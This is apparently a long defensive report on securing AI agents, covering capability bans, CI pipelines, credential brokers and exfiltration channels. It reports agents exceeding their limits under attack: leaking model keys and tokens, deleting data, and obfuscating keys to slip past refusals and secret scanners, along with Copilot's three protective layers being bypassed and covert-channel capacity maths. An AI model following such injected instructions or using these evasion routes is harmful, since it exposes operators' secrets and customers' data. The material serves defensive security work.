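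- Staging suits writes that software can express as a limited request and that somebody can check before they do harm. Pull requests, public comments, documentation changes and individual refunds all fit.
- Neither is necessary for writes to a temporary sandbox that the operator deletes after the run, or for plain-text drafts that only the user will read. A label from a fixed list is usually safe as well, unless it triggers another workflow.

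Even a private message can belong in a stricter group. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, where an agent could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain external images, and opening such an email could send data to an attacker. A plain-text draft wouldn't have had this problem.

The pairwise ban is the safer default for a designer who hasn't traced where an agent's writes go. Meta's rule permits more useful work, but a designer can apply it properly only after tracing those writes. The two cases don't show how often careful designers would misapply the rule. The documentation attack stopped at a proposal, and in the Cline case the bot had access to a secret and may not have been the attacker's entry point.

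An experiment could come closer to answering this question. Developers would set up agents with A and C, list every system that matters, and cut off the agents' access to those systems. Attackers would then look for harmful writes the developers had missed. If they rarely found any, Meta would have good grounds for letting such agents run unsupervised. If they often did, a ban with named exceptions would be the better rule.

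The experiment would have to follow each write until other systems had used it. A benchmark such as AgentDojo, which inspects the results when the agent finishes its task, would miss a poisoned cache that does nothing until the nightly release. Researchers could also test staging by slipping harmful proposals in among real pull requests and counting how many the reviewers merge.

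## Should agents in build pipelines reach secrets or production data?

Cline's triage bot could share a cache with the release workflow because both ran in the same build pipeline. Such sharing is normal in continuous integration (CI), where one service handles everything from outsiders' proposed changes to the finished release. The proposed ban would bar CI agents from production data. Credentials need separate treatment because almost every CI agent needs at least one, the API key it uses to call its model.

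### What happens during a run

Suppose the online shop keeps its website's code in a public repository on GitHub and has an agent review proposed changes. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, describe how such automation works. A maintainer writes a workflow file that lists the events that start a run and the steps it carries out. If a stranger opens a pull request, the run goes roughly like this:

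1. **Event.** GitHub looks for workflow files that list a new pull request as a trigger. A new issue, a comment, a schedule, a maintainer's click or the end of another run can also be a trigger.
2. **Runner.** GitHub starts a temporary virtual machine, called a runner, though some companies supply their own machines. The runner works through one or more jobs, each of which is a list of steps.
3. **Credentials.** GitHub gives the job a token for the repository. The workflow file can add other secrets, such as a cloud login, a key for publishing packages or the model key. These usually arrive as environment variables, which are named values that a program normally passes on to every program it starts.
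4. **Code.** A standard step copies the repository to the runner, including the stranger's changes. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, found that this step also writes the repository token into a settings file inside the copy.
5. **Agent.** Another step combines the maintainers' instructions with the pull request's title and description, then starts the agent with whatever tools the workflow allows. These often include a shell.
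6. **Outputs.** The agent posts its review as a comment, and the runner keeps a log. The job may also save files, called artefacts, for people to download or for later jobs to use. GitHub then discards the virtual machine, but the comment, log and artefacts remain.

### One trust domain

By default, everything in such a run shares what GitHub calls a single trust domain, so a misbehaving agent can look up the credentials on the runner, interfere with other tools and contact any server. This is convenient for ordinary scripts, which the maintainers chose and which do the same thing every time. But an agent in the same position reads text from strangers, has access to the operator's credentials and can publish what it finds. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and the agent has it even if nobody has added a tool.

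GitHub helps by withholding secrets, by default, from runs that start with a pull request from a fork (Guan, 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*). But an agent needs a model key to review anything, so some maintainers choose another trigger that supplies the secrets. Isbarov and colleagues made this change to Google's workflow before they tested it. The default also doesn't cover runs that start with a new issue.

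Agents are common in build pipelines. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that referred to Google's. Many of these workflows may respond only to maintainers.

Wang and colleagues wrote a program to find dangerous workflows by tracing text from issues, pull requests and comments into agents' prompts and on to later steps. They ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted actions (ready-made steps that call a model). It flagged 519 vulnerabilities, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable, about one for every 27 workflows. They also examined 1,033 of the actions. Only 21 let a maintainer specify who may call the model, although a maintainer can write that check into the workflow instead.

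The harm from an "exploitable" workflow can be minor or serious. In one example, simplified from a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository, an agent reads each new issue and suggests labels, which a separate job then applies. An attacker could get the wrong label onto an issue, which would do little harm. If the separate job deployed software instead, the same structure would be dangerous. Taking away an agent's tools therefore doesn't isolate it if a more powerful job acts on its answers.

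A stranger can also give an agent instructions that appear to come from the project's owner. Coding agents look for a file of standing instructions in the project, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Isbarov and colleagues put their own version in a pull request. The runner copied it along with the other changes, and the agent loaded it with the operator's authority before starting the review. They say the best models increasingly resist commands in a pull request's description, but not commands in the instruction file. Two of the attacks using such files also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

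The team tested workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, running each attack on real, temporary repositories. At least one high-severity attack succeeded against each provider's agent in the configurations tested. The outcome often depended on details of the runner. The team compared 69 attack routes with simulations. Of these, 14 worked on GitHub, but AgentDojo's simulated environment predicted that 10 of those 14 would fail. Its simulated shell returned nothing where a real runner would have returned a token. A good score in a simulated office is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe in a build pipeline.

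### Credentials that agents have leaked

In June 2026, Microsoft described a flaw in Claude Code Action. The agent's shell commands ran in a sandbox from which Anthropic had removed the workflow's secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox, in the agent's main process, where the secrets were still present.

Microsoft's researchers set up a lab repository that let people without write access start the agent, then gave the agent instructions like those an attacker could put in an issue. The agent used the file tool to read the API key for its model. As instructed, it altered the key before printing it, so the model didn't refuse to reveal it and GitHub's scanner for known credential types didn't recognise it. Depending on the workflow's settings, an attacker could have collected the key from a comment, a web request or the run's log.

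Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic mitigated it on 5 May by blocking the file tool from opening the system files that had exposed the secrets.

Guan, a security researcher, had published three similar attacks on 15 April, and he shares credit for two of them with other researchers. He named the technique Comment and Control because GitHub carries both the attacker's instructions and the stolen credentials, so the attacker doesn't need an outside server.

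| Agent | Where the instructions were | What leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Model key and GitHub token, in a comment and the log | Blocked one command, updated its documentation, paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Model key, in a public comment | Paid $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, in a pull request | Said it was exploring further restrictions, paid $500 |

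SecurityWeek reports that in the attack on Anthropic's agent, the credentials could appear in the review as a security finding. Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that Anthropic blocked only one of several commands that reveal the same information, and recommends listing the tools an agent may use instead of those it may not.

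GitHub had protected Copilot Agent with three extra layers, and Guan got past all of them. Copilot's software removed secrets from the shell's environment, but the shell could inspect other processes on the same machine that still had them. A scanner checked the agent's changes for credentials but missed them when they were encoded. A firewall limited which sites the agent could contact, but it had to allow GitHub, where the agent published the stolen credentials as part of its pull request. GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of the design.

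Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that in August 2026 the security company Novee presented further critical vulnerabilities in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which an attacker could exploit through a single untrusted issue. Novee found them in the vendors' own repositories, under the default configurations.

In these attacks, experienced vendors repeatedly failed to hide a secret from an agent on the same machine. That is a good reason to keep valuable secrets off any machine where an agent processes outsiders' text. The attacks were researchers' demonstrations, so they don't show how often thieves succeed.

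### Why production data needs its own rule

A company can replace a stolen key soon after it notices the theft, but it can't undo the exposure of customers' home addresses. Suppose the shop's engineers connect their review agent to the live order database so it can test changes against real orders. Anyone who can open a pull request can then start a process with access to customers' records.

Far more people can read the agent's output than can log in to the database. In a public repository, outsiders can read the comments and logs, and artefacts may be available long after the run. Even in a private one, every developer at the company may be able to read the output. Software that hides secrets in logs usually searches for specific passwords and keys, so it would miss the names of the shop's customers.

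Tests also copy the data they use. A failed test often prints the record that made it fail. The agent might save a real order as a sample file and commit it to the repository, so every later copy of the project would include it. If the customer asked the shop to delete their data, deleting the order from the database wouldn't remove those copies.

If the connection permits changes, a mistake also affects live orders. Tests routinely create, alter and delete records, which is harmless in a temporary database. An agent that mistook the live database for a temporary one could cause a data loss like Replit's.

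The danger that outsiders will start runs exists only when the repository is open to them. The other three dangers remain even in a private repository where every author is an employee, so the proposed ban covers all CI agents.

The attacks that Microsoft and Guan describe took credentials, not customers' records, and the intruder at Cline used a publishing token. The case for barring production data therefore relies on inference from those attacks and evidence from outside CI. The closest example is a 2025 demonstration that used the MCP server of Supabase, a database hosting company.

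*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack scenario from a team called General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the database with a credential that bypasses the rules on who may see which rows, and one of the tickets contains an attacker's instructions. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), those instructions could make the agent fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker can see.

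The data left through the database, so a firewall around the agent wouldn't have stopped it. Read-only access would have closed this route, but a CI agent with read-only access could still publish data in comments and logs. A CI agent could also be easier to attack, because opening an issue may be enough to start the agent. In the demonstration, the attacker had to wait for a developer to look at the tickets. But this was a staged attack on an assistant that a developer was using directly. It shows that the route exists but doesn't measure how often a current model would follow the instructions.

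Keeping the database password off the agent's runner isn't enough if the agent can start another workflow that has it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this privilege amplification. In one of its hypothetical examples, an agent follows malicious comments in a pull request and starts a workflow that deploys software to production without proper approval. The ban therefore has to cover every workflow the agent can start.

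### GitHub's agent without secrets

GitHub built its Agentic Workflows system on the assumption that an attacker may take over the agent. Besides staging the agent's writes through safe outputs, the system separates the agent from the credentials that its work requires. It has four main parts:

- **Agent container.** The agent runs in its own container, which has access to the code and development tools but not to the model key or tool credentials.
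- **API proxy.** A proxy in a separate container holds the model key. The agent sends its model requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them to the provider.
- **MCP gateway.** The gateway holds the credentials for tools and starts each tool server in a container of its own. It can restrict which operations a server offers, for example by letting the agent read issues but not delete repositories.
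- **Firewall.** The agent's web traffic has to pass through a firewall, which forwards it only to domains that the workflow's author has allowed.

Under this design, an agent tricked by Microsoft's instructions could read every environment variable in its container without finding the model key. GitHub's design moves the secret to another container, whereas Anthropic's fix blocked one way of reaching it. The protection applies only to workflows built with GitHub's system, not to those that call Claude Code Action or competing tools directly.

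Goel's small experiment suggests that an agent can still do its job after secrets are removed from its environment. An agent running on GPT-5.1 leaked secrets in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, it predictably leaked none in another ten runs. It completed its task every time in both conditions, so the tasks evidently didn't require the secrets. In a separate test, Goel filtered injected instructions out of the files that the agent read, but this only reduced leaks from nine runs in ten to five.

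GitHub also limits whose text the agent sees. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the gateway in a public repository by default shows the agent only content written by the project's owners, members and collaborators. A bot that triages strangers' bug reports can't work under this default, so its maintainers have to relax it for the job that most needs protection.

GitHub describes a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility", because coding agents need compilers, scripts and much of the software on the runner, and many break in a bare container. Reinstalling everything inside the container would duplicate the runner's set-up and require the firewall to allow more sites. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to many of the runner's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The tools keep working, but the protection depends on covering every folder that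 might hold a secret.

Maintainers also have to work out which sites and tools each workflow needs. If a test needs a password, as a trial purchase through a payment company's test server does, the agent can't run it inside its container. A tool behind the gateway or a separate job has to run it instead.

Even so, a hijacked agent can still use the model key without seeing it. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't verify the identity of code already running in the agent's container. Hostile code there could presumably run up the company's model bill, although it couldn't take the key elsewhere. The design also relies on the firewall, gateway, container software and operating system working correctly. It doesn't cover covert channels, which signal data indirectly, for example through the timing of permitted requests.

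An agent without secrets may still be able to read production data, for example if an earlier step copies the shop's order table to the runner. GitHub's system searches the agent's prompts and outputs for the exact values of known secrets, then saves them as artefacts. That search wouldn't find a customer's address, or a key that the agent had altered, as happened in Microsoft's test. A second model checks the agent's output for leaks before any staged write goes ahead, but this check depends on the model's judgment.

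### What could replace live data

Real data contains cases that nobody thought to test, such as an account created under an old system or an order paid partly with an expired voucher. Some faults also depend on one person's records in the live database. On Hacker News, consumer451, who uses Supabase's MCP server all day, gives the example of a user who can't see the button for creating a project. The agent looks up that user's permissions and checks whether the interface tests for the right ones. This is one developer's experience of working with an agent directly, but an engineer who wanted a CI agent to investigate live faults would need to give it the same access.

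Most tests can use synthetic data, invented records in the same format as real ones. If engineers invent the records from the database's structure alone, no customer's details can leak and a mistaken deletion does almost no harm. Software that generates records by imitating real ones may copy some real details. Synthetic data also includes only the oddities that someone thought to add, so it may not trigger a fault that affects only the shop's oldest accounts.

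A masked snapshot does include those accounts. It is a copy of the live database in which software has replaced names, addresses and other identifying details. The agent can't damage live records by changing the copy. However, someone who knows that a neighbour ordered a wheelchair on a certain day might still recognise the order. Free text is harder to mask, since a support ticket may mention a name in the middle of a sentence. The ticket could also contain hidden instructions, so a snapshot can expose the agent to a stranger's text even when a trusted person or system started the run. The job that makes the snapshot has to read the unmasked database, so ordinary software should do it rather than an agent.

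Narrow queries are a better way to investigate many live faults. A small service outside the runner would hold the database credential and answer only questions engineers had defined in advance. For consumer451's fault, the agent could ask whether the account has permission to create projects and get a "yes" or "no", which reveals nothing else about the account and can't contain an instruction. But an attacker who could choose the account number could ask about every account, and enough answers about one person could form a detailed record, so the service would need to limit who can ask and how often.

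Diagnosing some faults requires complete records, which a separate job can provide if only maintainers can start it and only authorised staff can see its logs and artefacts. Both restrictions are needed because a maintainer can be tricked into starting the job. In Guan's attack on Copilot, the victim assigned the issue to the agent without seeing the instructions hidden in it. Isbarov and colleagues note the same weakness in requiring a maintainer to approve each run. Approving a run restores the exposure, and withholding approval blocks the automated review along with the attack.

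The separate job should therefore use only code that maintainers have already merged, and its agent shouldn't read outsiders' issues or comments. The job also shouldn't share a cache with jobs that handle outsiders' text. Malicious code that a reviewer missed could still run, and the agent could still make mistakes. Read-only access would prevent either from changing live records, but not from disclosing them.

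With these substitutes, the shop would lose little by barring every agent in its ordinary pipeline from live records. Its review agent would test changes against synthetic orders. If some customers couldn't check out, an engineer would try a narrow query first and start the private job only if the result wasn't enough.

The shop can't apply the same ban to every secret, because the agent's requests to its model need a key. Where outsiders' text can reach the agent, the key should be behind a proxy like GitHub's. For workflows that use keys directly, Microsoft recommends giving each workflow its own key, with only the permissions it needs and, if possible, alerts for unusual use. A thief could then do less with a stolen key, and the shop would be more likely to notice.

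## Can external requests be made safe beside secrets?

The shop's review agent needs only a model key, but its support agent needs a password for the order database, a key for the courier's tracking service and perhaps another for the payment company. The third proposed ban would forbid an agent that can read any of these credentials from sending information outside the company. The Agents Rule of Two would allow the combination as long as the agent read nothing untrustworthy.

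### Why secrets are a special case

A thief who steals the shop's database password, rather than one customer's order history, can read every customer's records, including those of people who order after the theft. Fixing the agent doesn't end the attack. The shop also has to notice the leak, replace the password and update every program that uses it. Even then, a new password doesn't recover the records the thief has already copied, and OpenAI warns in its enterprise guide that disclosure can't always be undone.

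Restricting an agent to trusted text doesn't remove the danger. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. The prompt included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't give a success rate for such emails in general. But because the instructions came from the agent's own user, a filter for untrusted content had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network and file access would have prevented this, and adds that a human contractor would have followed the same script.

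An agent can also leak a secret without any attacker. Suppose the courier's service rejects a request and repeats the key in its error message. An agent looking for a fix might search the web for the whole message or paste it into a public bug report.

The objection to a strict ban is that it would rule out most useful agents. An agent can't track parcels without identifying itself to the courier, or work on private code without logging in to the repository. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, argues that a useful agent is by design allowed to communicate. If so, the shop needs a way to allow authenticated requests without letting them leak credentials.

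### The ways out

Information can leave through at least six kinds of channel:

- Web requests: an address can contain data as well as a destination. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses people request.
- Search queries: the search service receives whatever the agent types. Willison passed on a report in September 2025 that hidden text in a PDF could make the agent in Notion, a workplace app, send out a client list through its search tool.
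- Messages: an email or chat message can reach more than its recipients. Slack and Telegram can show previews of links, and PromptArmor warns that loading a preview contacts the link's server before anyone clicks.
- Public comments: anyone can read a review or an issue in a public repository, which is how Guan collected credentials from coding agents.
- Rendered images: to display an image, the user's app requests it from a server, so an agent without a web tool can still cause a web request.
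- Uploads to approved services: a service may accept files into any customer's account, including an attacker's.

A list of the agent's tools shows only some of the ways it can send data out. If the shop removed the support agent's browser but kept displaying images in its replies, the agent could still send data out.

### Five approved channels that leaked

Vendors know about these channels and often restrict them to approved destinations. Willison has collected five cases in which researchers got data out anyway:

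- Salesforce AgentForce (September 2025): the product loaded images only from listed domains, but one of those domains had expired. Researchers registered it and received details of sales leads.
- Google Antigravity (November 2025): the coding tool's browser could visit only listed domains, but the default list included a service on which anyone can record incoming requests.
- Claude Cowork (January 2026): Anthropic's desktop assistant could contact Anthropic's own API, which accepted uploads to any customer's account. An attacker could have the user's files sent to an account of their own.
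- Microsoft Copilot Cowork (May 2026): opening an email that the agent had sent to its own user could give an attacker links for downloading the user's files without a login.
- Claude's web fetch tool (July 2026): as Ayush Paul showed, Claude could spell out private details through the links it clicked.

These were demonstrations rather than known thefts. Most of the vendors' restrictions worked as specified, but their designers had approved a destination without establishing who could read the data sent there. An approved destination is external if an outsider can read the data it receives, regardless of who owns the domain. The shop's own website is therefore external if the shop's agent can post product reviews there.

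Anthropic came to a similar view after the Cowork leak. It had thought of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations, but now thinks each entry is better understood as a "capability grant" covering every function the domain offers. Approving a site so an agent can read its documentation may also let the agent use the site's upload form and comment box.

An agent can send information out even when it only reads from external sites. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2026) records a flaw in Claude Code, which had pre-approved all of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an agent that only fetched files from an attacker's page could pass data to the attacker through the download counts.

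### How much a narrow channel carries

Suppose the shop allows its agent to open only a fixed set of addresses, exactly as written. An attacker who can see the requests can still learn from the agent's choices. With two addresses, one could stand for 0 and the other for 1, so each request would carry one bit. More generally, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, give the capacity of a choice among k addresses as log₂(k) bits. A secret of H bits therefore needs at least n requests, where

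n ≥ H / log₂(k)

For a random 240-bit key and 256 addresses, log₂(256) = 8 and the minimum is 240/8 = 30 requests.

| Permitted addresses | Bits per request | Minimum requests for a 240-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 240 |
| 16 | 4 | 60 |
| 256 | 8 | 30 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 15 |

An agent that can write its own addresses can send out the whole key in one request. The key fits into 40 characters of base64, a common way of writing data as text that carries at most six bits per character.

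Fixed addresses therefore slow a leak greatly, but shortening the list further has less effect. Cutting it from 65,536 addresses to 256 only doubles the number of requests the attacker needs. A limit on requests is more useful because it caps the total leak. If the agent can make m requests among k addresses, its choices reveal at most about m × log₂(k) bits. Five requests among 256 addresses reveal at most 40 bits of the key, leaving at least 200 unknown, which is too many to guess. Developers who use Claude's web fetch tool through Anthropic's API can set such a limit, according to Willison in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

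The limit has to cover the whole time the secret is in use. At five requests a day, an attacker who hijacked the agent every day could have the whole key after six days. If the shop replaced the key each night, the attacker would never get more than 40 bits of any one key.

Short secrets are much harder to protect this way. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so two requests, each to one of 256 addresses, are enough to leak it. A single request can leak a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a customer has missed a payment.

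The Embrace The Red security research blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. This helps more when the list of addresses is short. With 26 addresses, one for each letter, the agent could visit them in 26! different orders, which can encode about 88 bits. Stopping early adds less than two more bits, so the agent couldn't leak a 240-bit key in one session. With 256 addresses, the rule would only raise the minimum number of requests needed to leak the key from 30 to 31.

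These figures account only for which addresses the agent opens and in what order. Request timing can carry extra information, but an attacker may also need more requests than the minimum, because some arrive out of order or are answered from the browser's cache instead of being sent.

An agent can also leak information through ordinary browsing. Liang and colleagues offered agents links on different subjects and used the agents' choices to reconstruct what their users had asked. The reconstructions had an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means the attacker recovered every concept and added no wrong ones. Four existing defences, including FIDES, changed the score by less than 0.03. Costa and colleagues had knowingly left a gap of this kind in FIDES. The attack recovered users' questions and interests, but not credentials. An agent's choice of article normally depends on the question and not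 on any password it holds, so this kind of leak threatens private data more than keys.

Messages are harder to limit than addresses because their wording can vary in many ways. Metere proposes giving each destination a budget of hidden bits that refills over time. Software estimates how many bits each message could conceal, subtracts them from the budget, and delays or cancels suspicious messages once the budget runs out. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message, so the aim is to make leaks too slow to be useful. The tests used 15 known methods of hiding data in text, images and sound, and the software could underestimate how many bits are hidden by a method it doesn't recognise.

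### No network, or only known addresses

Cutting off the network is the strongest of these limits. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a summary of guidance from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, lists blocking outgoing connections by default as mandatory for coding agents. A person can approve exceptions, or a proxy can allow only those on a short list.

This can save the user time. Anthropic built a sandbox for Claude Code that denies network access by default and confines file changes to the project folder. Permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could do most of its work inside the sandbox without asking. The support agent would benefit less because it needs network access to reach the courier.

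A closed network also needs testing. OpenAI designed the environment where ChatGPT runs code to have no internet access, but *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel*, by Check Point Research, describes a way to send data out of it.

For agents that have to browse, OpenAI lets ChatGPT load a page automatically only if a separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found the page's exact address on the public web. An address ending in the shop's database password wouldn't be in the crawler's index, so ChatGPT would have to look elsewhere or show the user a warning. OpenAI chose this check over a list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that users may click through them without thinking. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the same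 check covers searches in its Deep Research tool.

The rule prevents an agent from putting a whole key into one address, but the agent can still choose among public addresses. OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its technical paper, according to Embrace The Red. The rule also protects only the features where engineers have applied it, and ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked an earlier version of it.

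Claude's API similarly limits its web fetch tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Willison points out that many applications paste strangers' text into what the API treats as the user's message. An attacker could then supply the addresses the agent chooses from.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that combines several of these restrictions. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network and an attacker can't see which pages ChatGPT opens.

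Users give up a lot in return. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing, and ChatGPT may not show images in its ordinary replies. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis, and Deep Research and agent mode are unavailable. Lockdown Mode would suit a director of the shop who asks ChatGPT about confidential contracts, but not a support agent that needs live tracking information.

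Lockdown Mode doesn't close every channel either. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay on. OpenAI advises them to avoid actions that write data, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see the effect. The five product cases suggest the same test for approved destinations.

OpenAI also warns that data may still escape through enabled apps, newly discovered techniques or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, which developers may well run on machines that hold credentials. Users with personal accounts can turn the setting off for a single chat, so an attacker could first ask them to do that in a deceptive email like the one in Anthropic's exercise.

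### A broker that holds the credential

All these remedies try to stop a secret from leaving the agent. A credential broker prevents it from reaching the agent to begin with. If the shop used one for parcel tracking, a request would go like this:

1. The agent asks the broker for the status of a parcel, through a tool that accepts only a parcel number.
2. The broker, which runs outside the agent's sandbox, checks that the agent may make this kind of request.
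3. The broker adds the courier's key and sends the request to an address that the shop's engineers fixed in advance.
4. The broker removes any credentials from the courier's reply and passes the rest to the agent.

GitHub's proxy for model keys applies the same idea. The support agent can now call an authenticated service without breaking the third ban, because it can't read the secret. Anthropic notes that if credentials never enter the sandbox, no user, model or attacker can leak them from it.

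The broker has to set the address in step 3, since an agent that could choose it might have the courier's key sent to an attacker's server. Step 4 matters because some services repeat a key in their error messages.

Some brokers give the agent a temporary token instead of attaching the credential themselves. The NVIDIA guidance recommends short-lived tokens over long-lived keys. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, and the machine gets a token with reduced permissions that can be cancelled separately. An agent can still leak such a token, but a thief gets less access and less time to use it.

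Hiding the user's credentials wouldn't have prevented the Cowork leak, because the agent made the upload with a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The key was in the same file as the hidden instructions. Anthropic has since added a proxy that rejects any request to its API without the session's own token. A broker should likewise refuse credentials that come from the agent.

### Misuse without theft

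Suppose the shop adds refunds to the broker. An attacker uses a ticket to persuade the agent to refund an order that arrived in perfect condition. The agent sends the broker a correctly formatted request, the broker adds a valid key, and the payment company returns the money. The attack works without the attacker ever seeing the key. The agent is still a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

OpenAI makes this distinction in its guide: "A runtime credential is not task authority". The key proves to the payment company that the request came from the shop, but not that anyone at the shop wanted to give this refund.

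Private data is exposed in the same way. A hijacked agent could ask the broker for another customer's address and include it in a reply to the attacker. The database password would stay secret, but the records it protects would leak unless the shop also checked labels on outgoing data.

The broker still leaves the shop much better off. A thief with the payment key could use it from anywhere until the shop replaced it. An attacker who controls only the agent has to go through the broker, can use only the operations it offers, and loses access when the session ends. The broker can also record every request.

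The shop can reduce the remaining harm by giving the broker narrower rules. The broker could look up only the orders of the customer whose ticket is open, and refund only the order in question, to the original card and up to the original price. Willison makes a similar recommendation for credentials that a coding agent has to see: they should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. The dishonest customer could still get a refund for an order that had nothing wrong with it, so an employee should approve refunds above a small amount.

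## How to write a rule that software can enforce

A credential broker keeps the courier's key away from the shop's support agent until an engineer gives the agent another tool that can open the file where the shop stores the key. Software can catch that change if somebody has recorded what each tool can do and written the rule precisely enough for a program to check.

### Forbidden sets

Let c(t) be the set of capabilities that a tool t gives an agent. A tool that opens settings files might have c(t) = {secrets}, and a browser might have c(t) = {untrusted content, external requests}. An agent with the toolset T has the capabilities of all its tools together:

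C(T) = ⋃ c(t), taken over every tool t in T

The policy lists forbidden sets of capabilities, and an agent may run only if C(T) contains none of them in full. If {secrets, external requests} is on the list, an agent could have the settings tool or the browser, but not both.

Some capabilities come from where an agent runs. Any agent in a build pipeline is a CI agent, whatever tools it has, and an agent may find a password in its environment variables. The software has to add these capabilities to C(T). The software should not count the harness's own calls to the model's provider, because otherwise every agent on a hosted model would count as making external requests.

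Adding a tool never fixes a violation, because the agent keeps every capability it already had. For example, a forbidden agent is still forbidden after an engineer gives it a tool for scanning its messages. An engineer can fix a violation by removing a tool, replacing it with a narrower one or splitting the job between agents. Using a broker is a form of replacement, since the agent loses the tool that reads the key and gains one that only looks up parcels. The software has to repeat the check whenever someone adds a tool, but not when someone removes one.

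Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, write rules like this in Answer Set Programming, a logic language. One of their examples denies any tool that combines shell access with network access:

```
deny(Tool) :-
    capability(Tool, shell_exec),
    network_access(Tool).
```

A standard solver takes a list of facts about each tool, works out which tools the rule denies, and can report the facts that led to each denial. Ravindran and Deochake compared this kind of logic program with ordinary code and with a language model that applied the same policy to the same facts. All three made the right decision in all 20 test scenarios, though the scenarios and the rules were designed together. The logic program was therefore no more accurate than the others, and its advantage is that it gives the same answer every time and shows its reasons.

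### The three pairings and the Rule of Two

The three proposed bans involve six capabilities: untrusted content, write access, running in CI, production data, secrets and external requests. An agent either has each one or doesn't, which makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Each ban prohibits one pair of capabilities, and no capability appears in more than one ban. An agent may have the first capability in a pair, the second or neither, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations are allowed.

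Meta's Agents Rule of Two groups most of the same capabilities into three properties. An agent has property A if it processes untrusted content, property B if it can access production data or secrets, and property C if it has write access or can make external requests. Running in CI doesn't count toward any of the three. The rule forbids having all three properties, so it forbids 18 of the 64 combinations and allows 46.

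| | Rule of Two allows | Rule of Two forbids | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairings allow | 26 | 1 | 27 |
| Three pairings forbid | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| Total | 46 | 18 | 64 |

Each rule forbids something the other allows. An agent that can only access secrets and make external requests breaks the pairwise rule but satisfies Meta's, because it reads nothing untrusted. The only combination that breaks Meta's rule but satisfies the pairwise rule is untrusted content, production data and external requests, outside CI.

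That one combination describes a support agent that reads a stranger's ticket, looks up customers' orders and sends email. An attacker could use the agent to steal the order history, yet it breaks none of the three bans, because it has no credential, can't change anything and doesn't run in a pipeline. Anyone who adopts the three banned pairings should also ban these three capabilities together. The policy would then allow 26 combinations, all of which satisfy the Rule of Two.

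The fourth set should cover all private data, not just production data, because an attacker would also want an employee's inbox or a company's source code.

### Separation of duty and the Chinese Wall

Companies applied rules like this to people long before they had agents. A clerk who can both register a supplier and approve payments can invent a supplier and pay it, so most companies give the two jobs to different people, a practice called separation of duty. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines the static form as a requirement that it take at least a certain number of users together to have all the permissions for a sensitive task.

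Software usually enforces a ban on combining capabilities by making roles exclusive. A static exclusion stops anyone from holding both roles, while a dynamic exclusion lets a person hold both but not use them in the same session. Identity-management products already do some of this. Evolveum's *Segregation of Duties* describes software that can refuse to assign two exclusive roles to one user or send the request for extra approval.

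An exclusion can fail even if nobody breaks it. Suppose the shop separates the role that registers suppliers from the role that pays them, and a manager later adds payment rights to the first role. The roles are still separate, but one clerk can now commit the fraud alone. A ban on combining two named tools has the same weakness, because another tool may gain the same capability as one of them.

The rule should name capabilities, because rules that name individual tools would soon be out of date. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) recommend this in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, which presents a framework they developed partly at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. They note that many search tools do the same job, while GitHub's MCP server alone can do many different ones.

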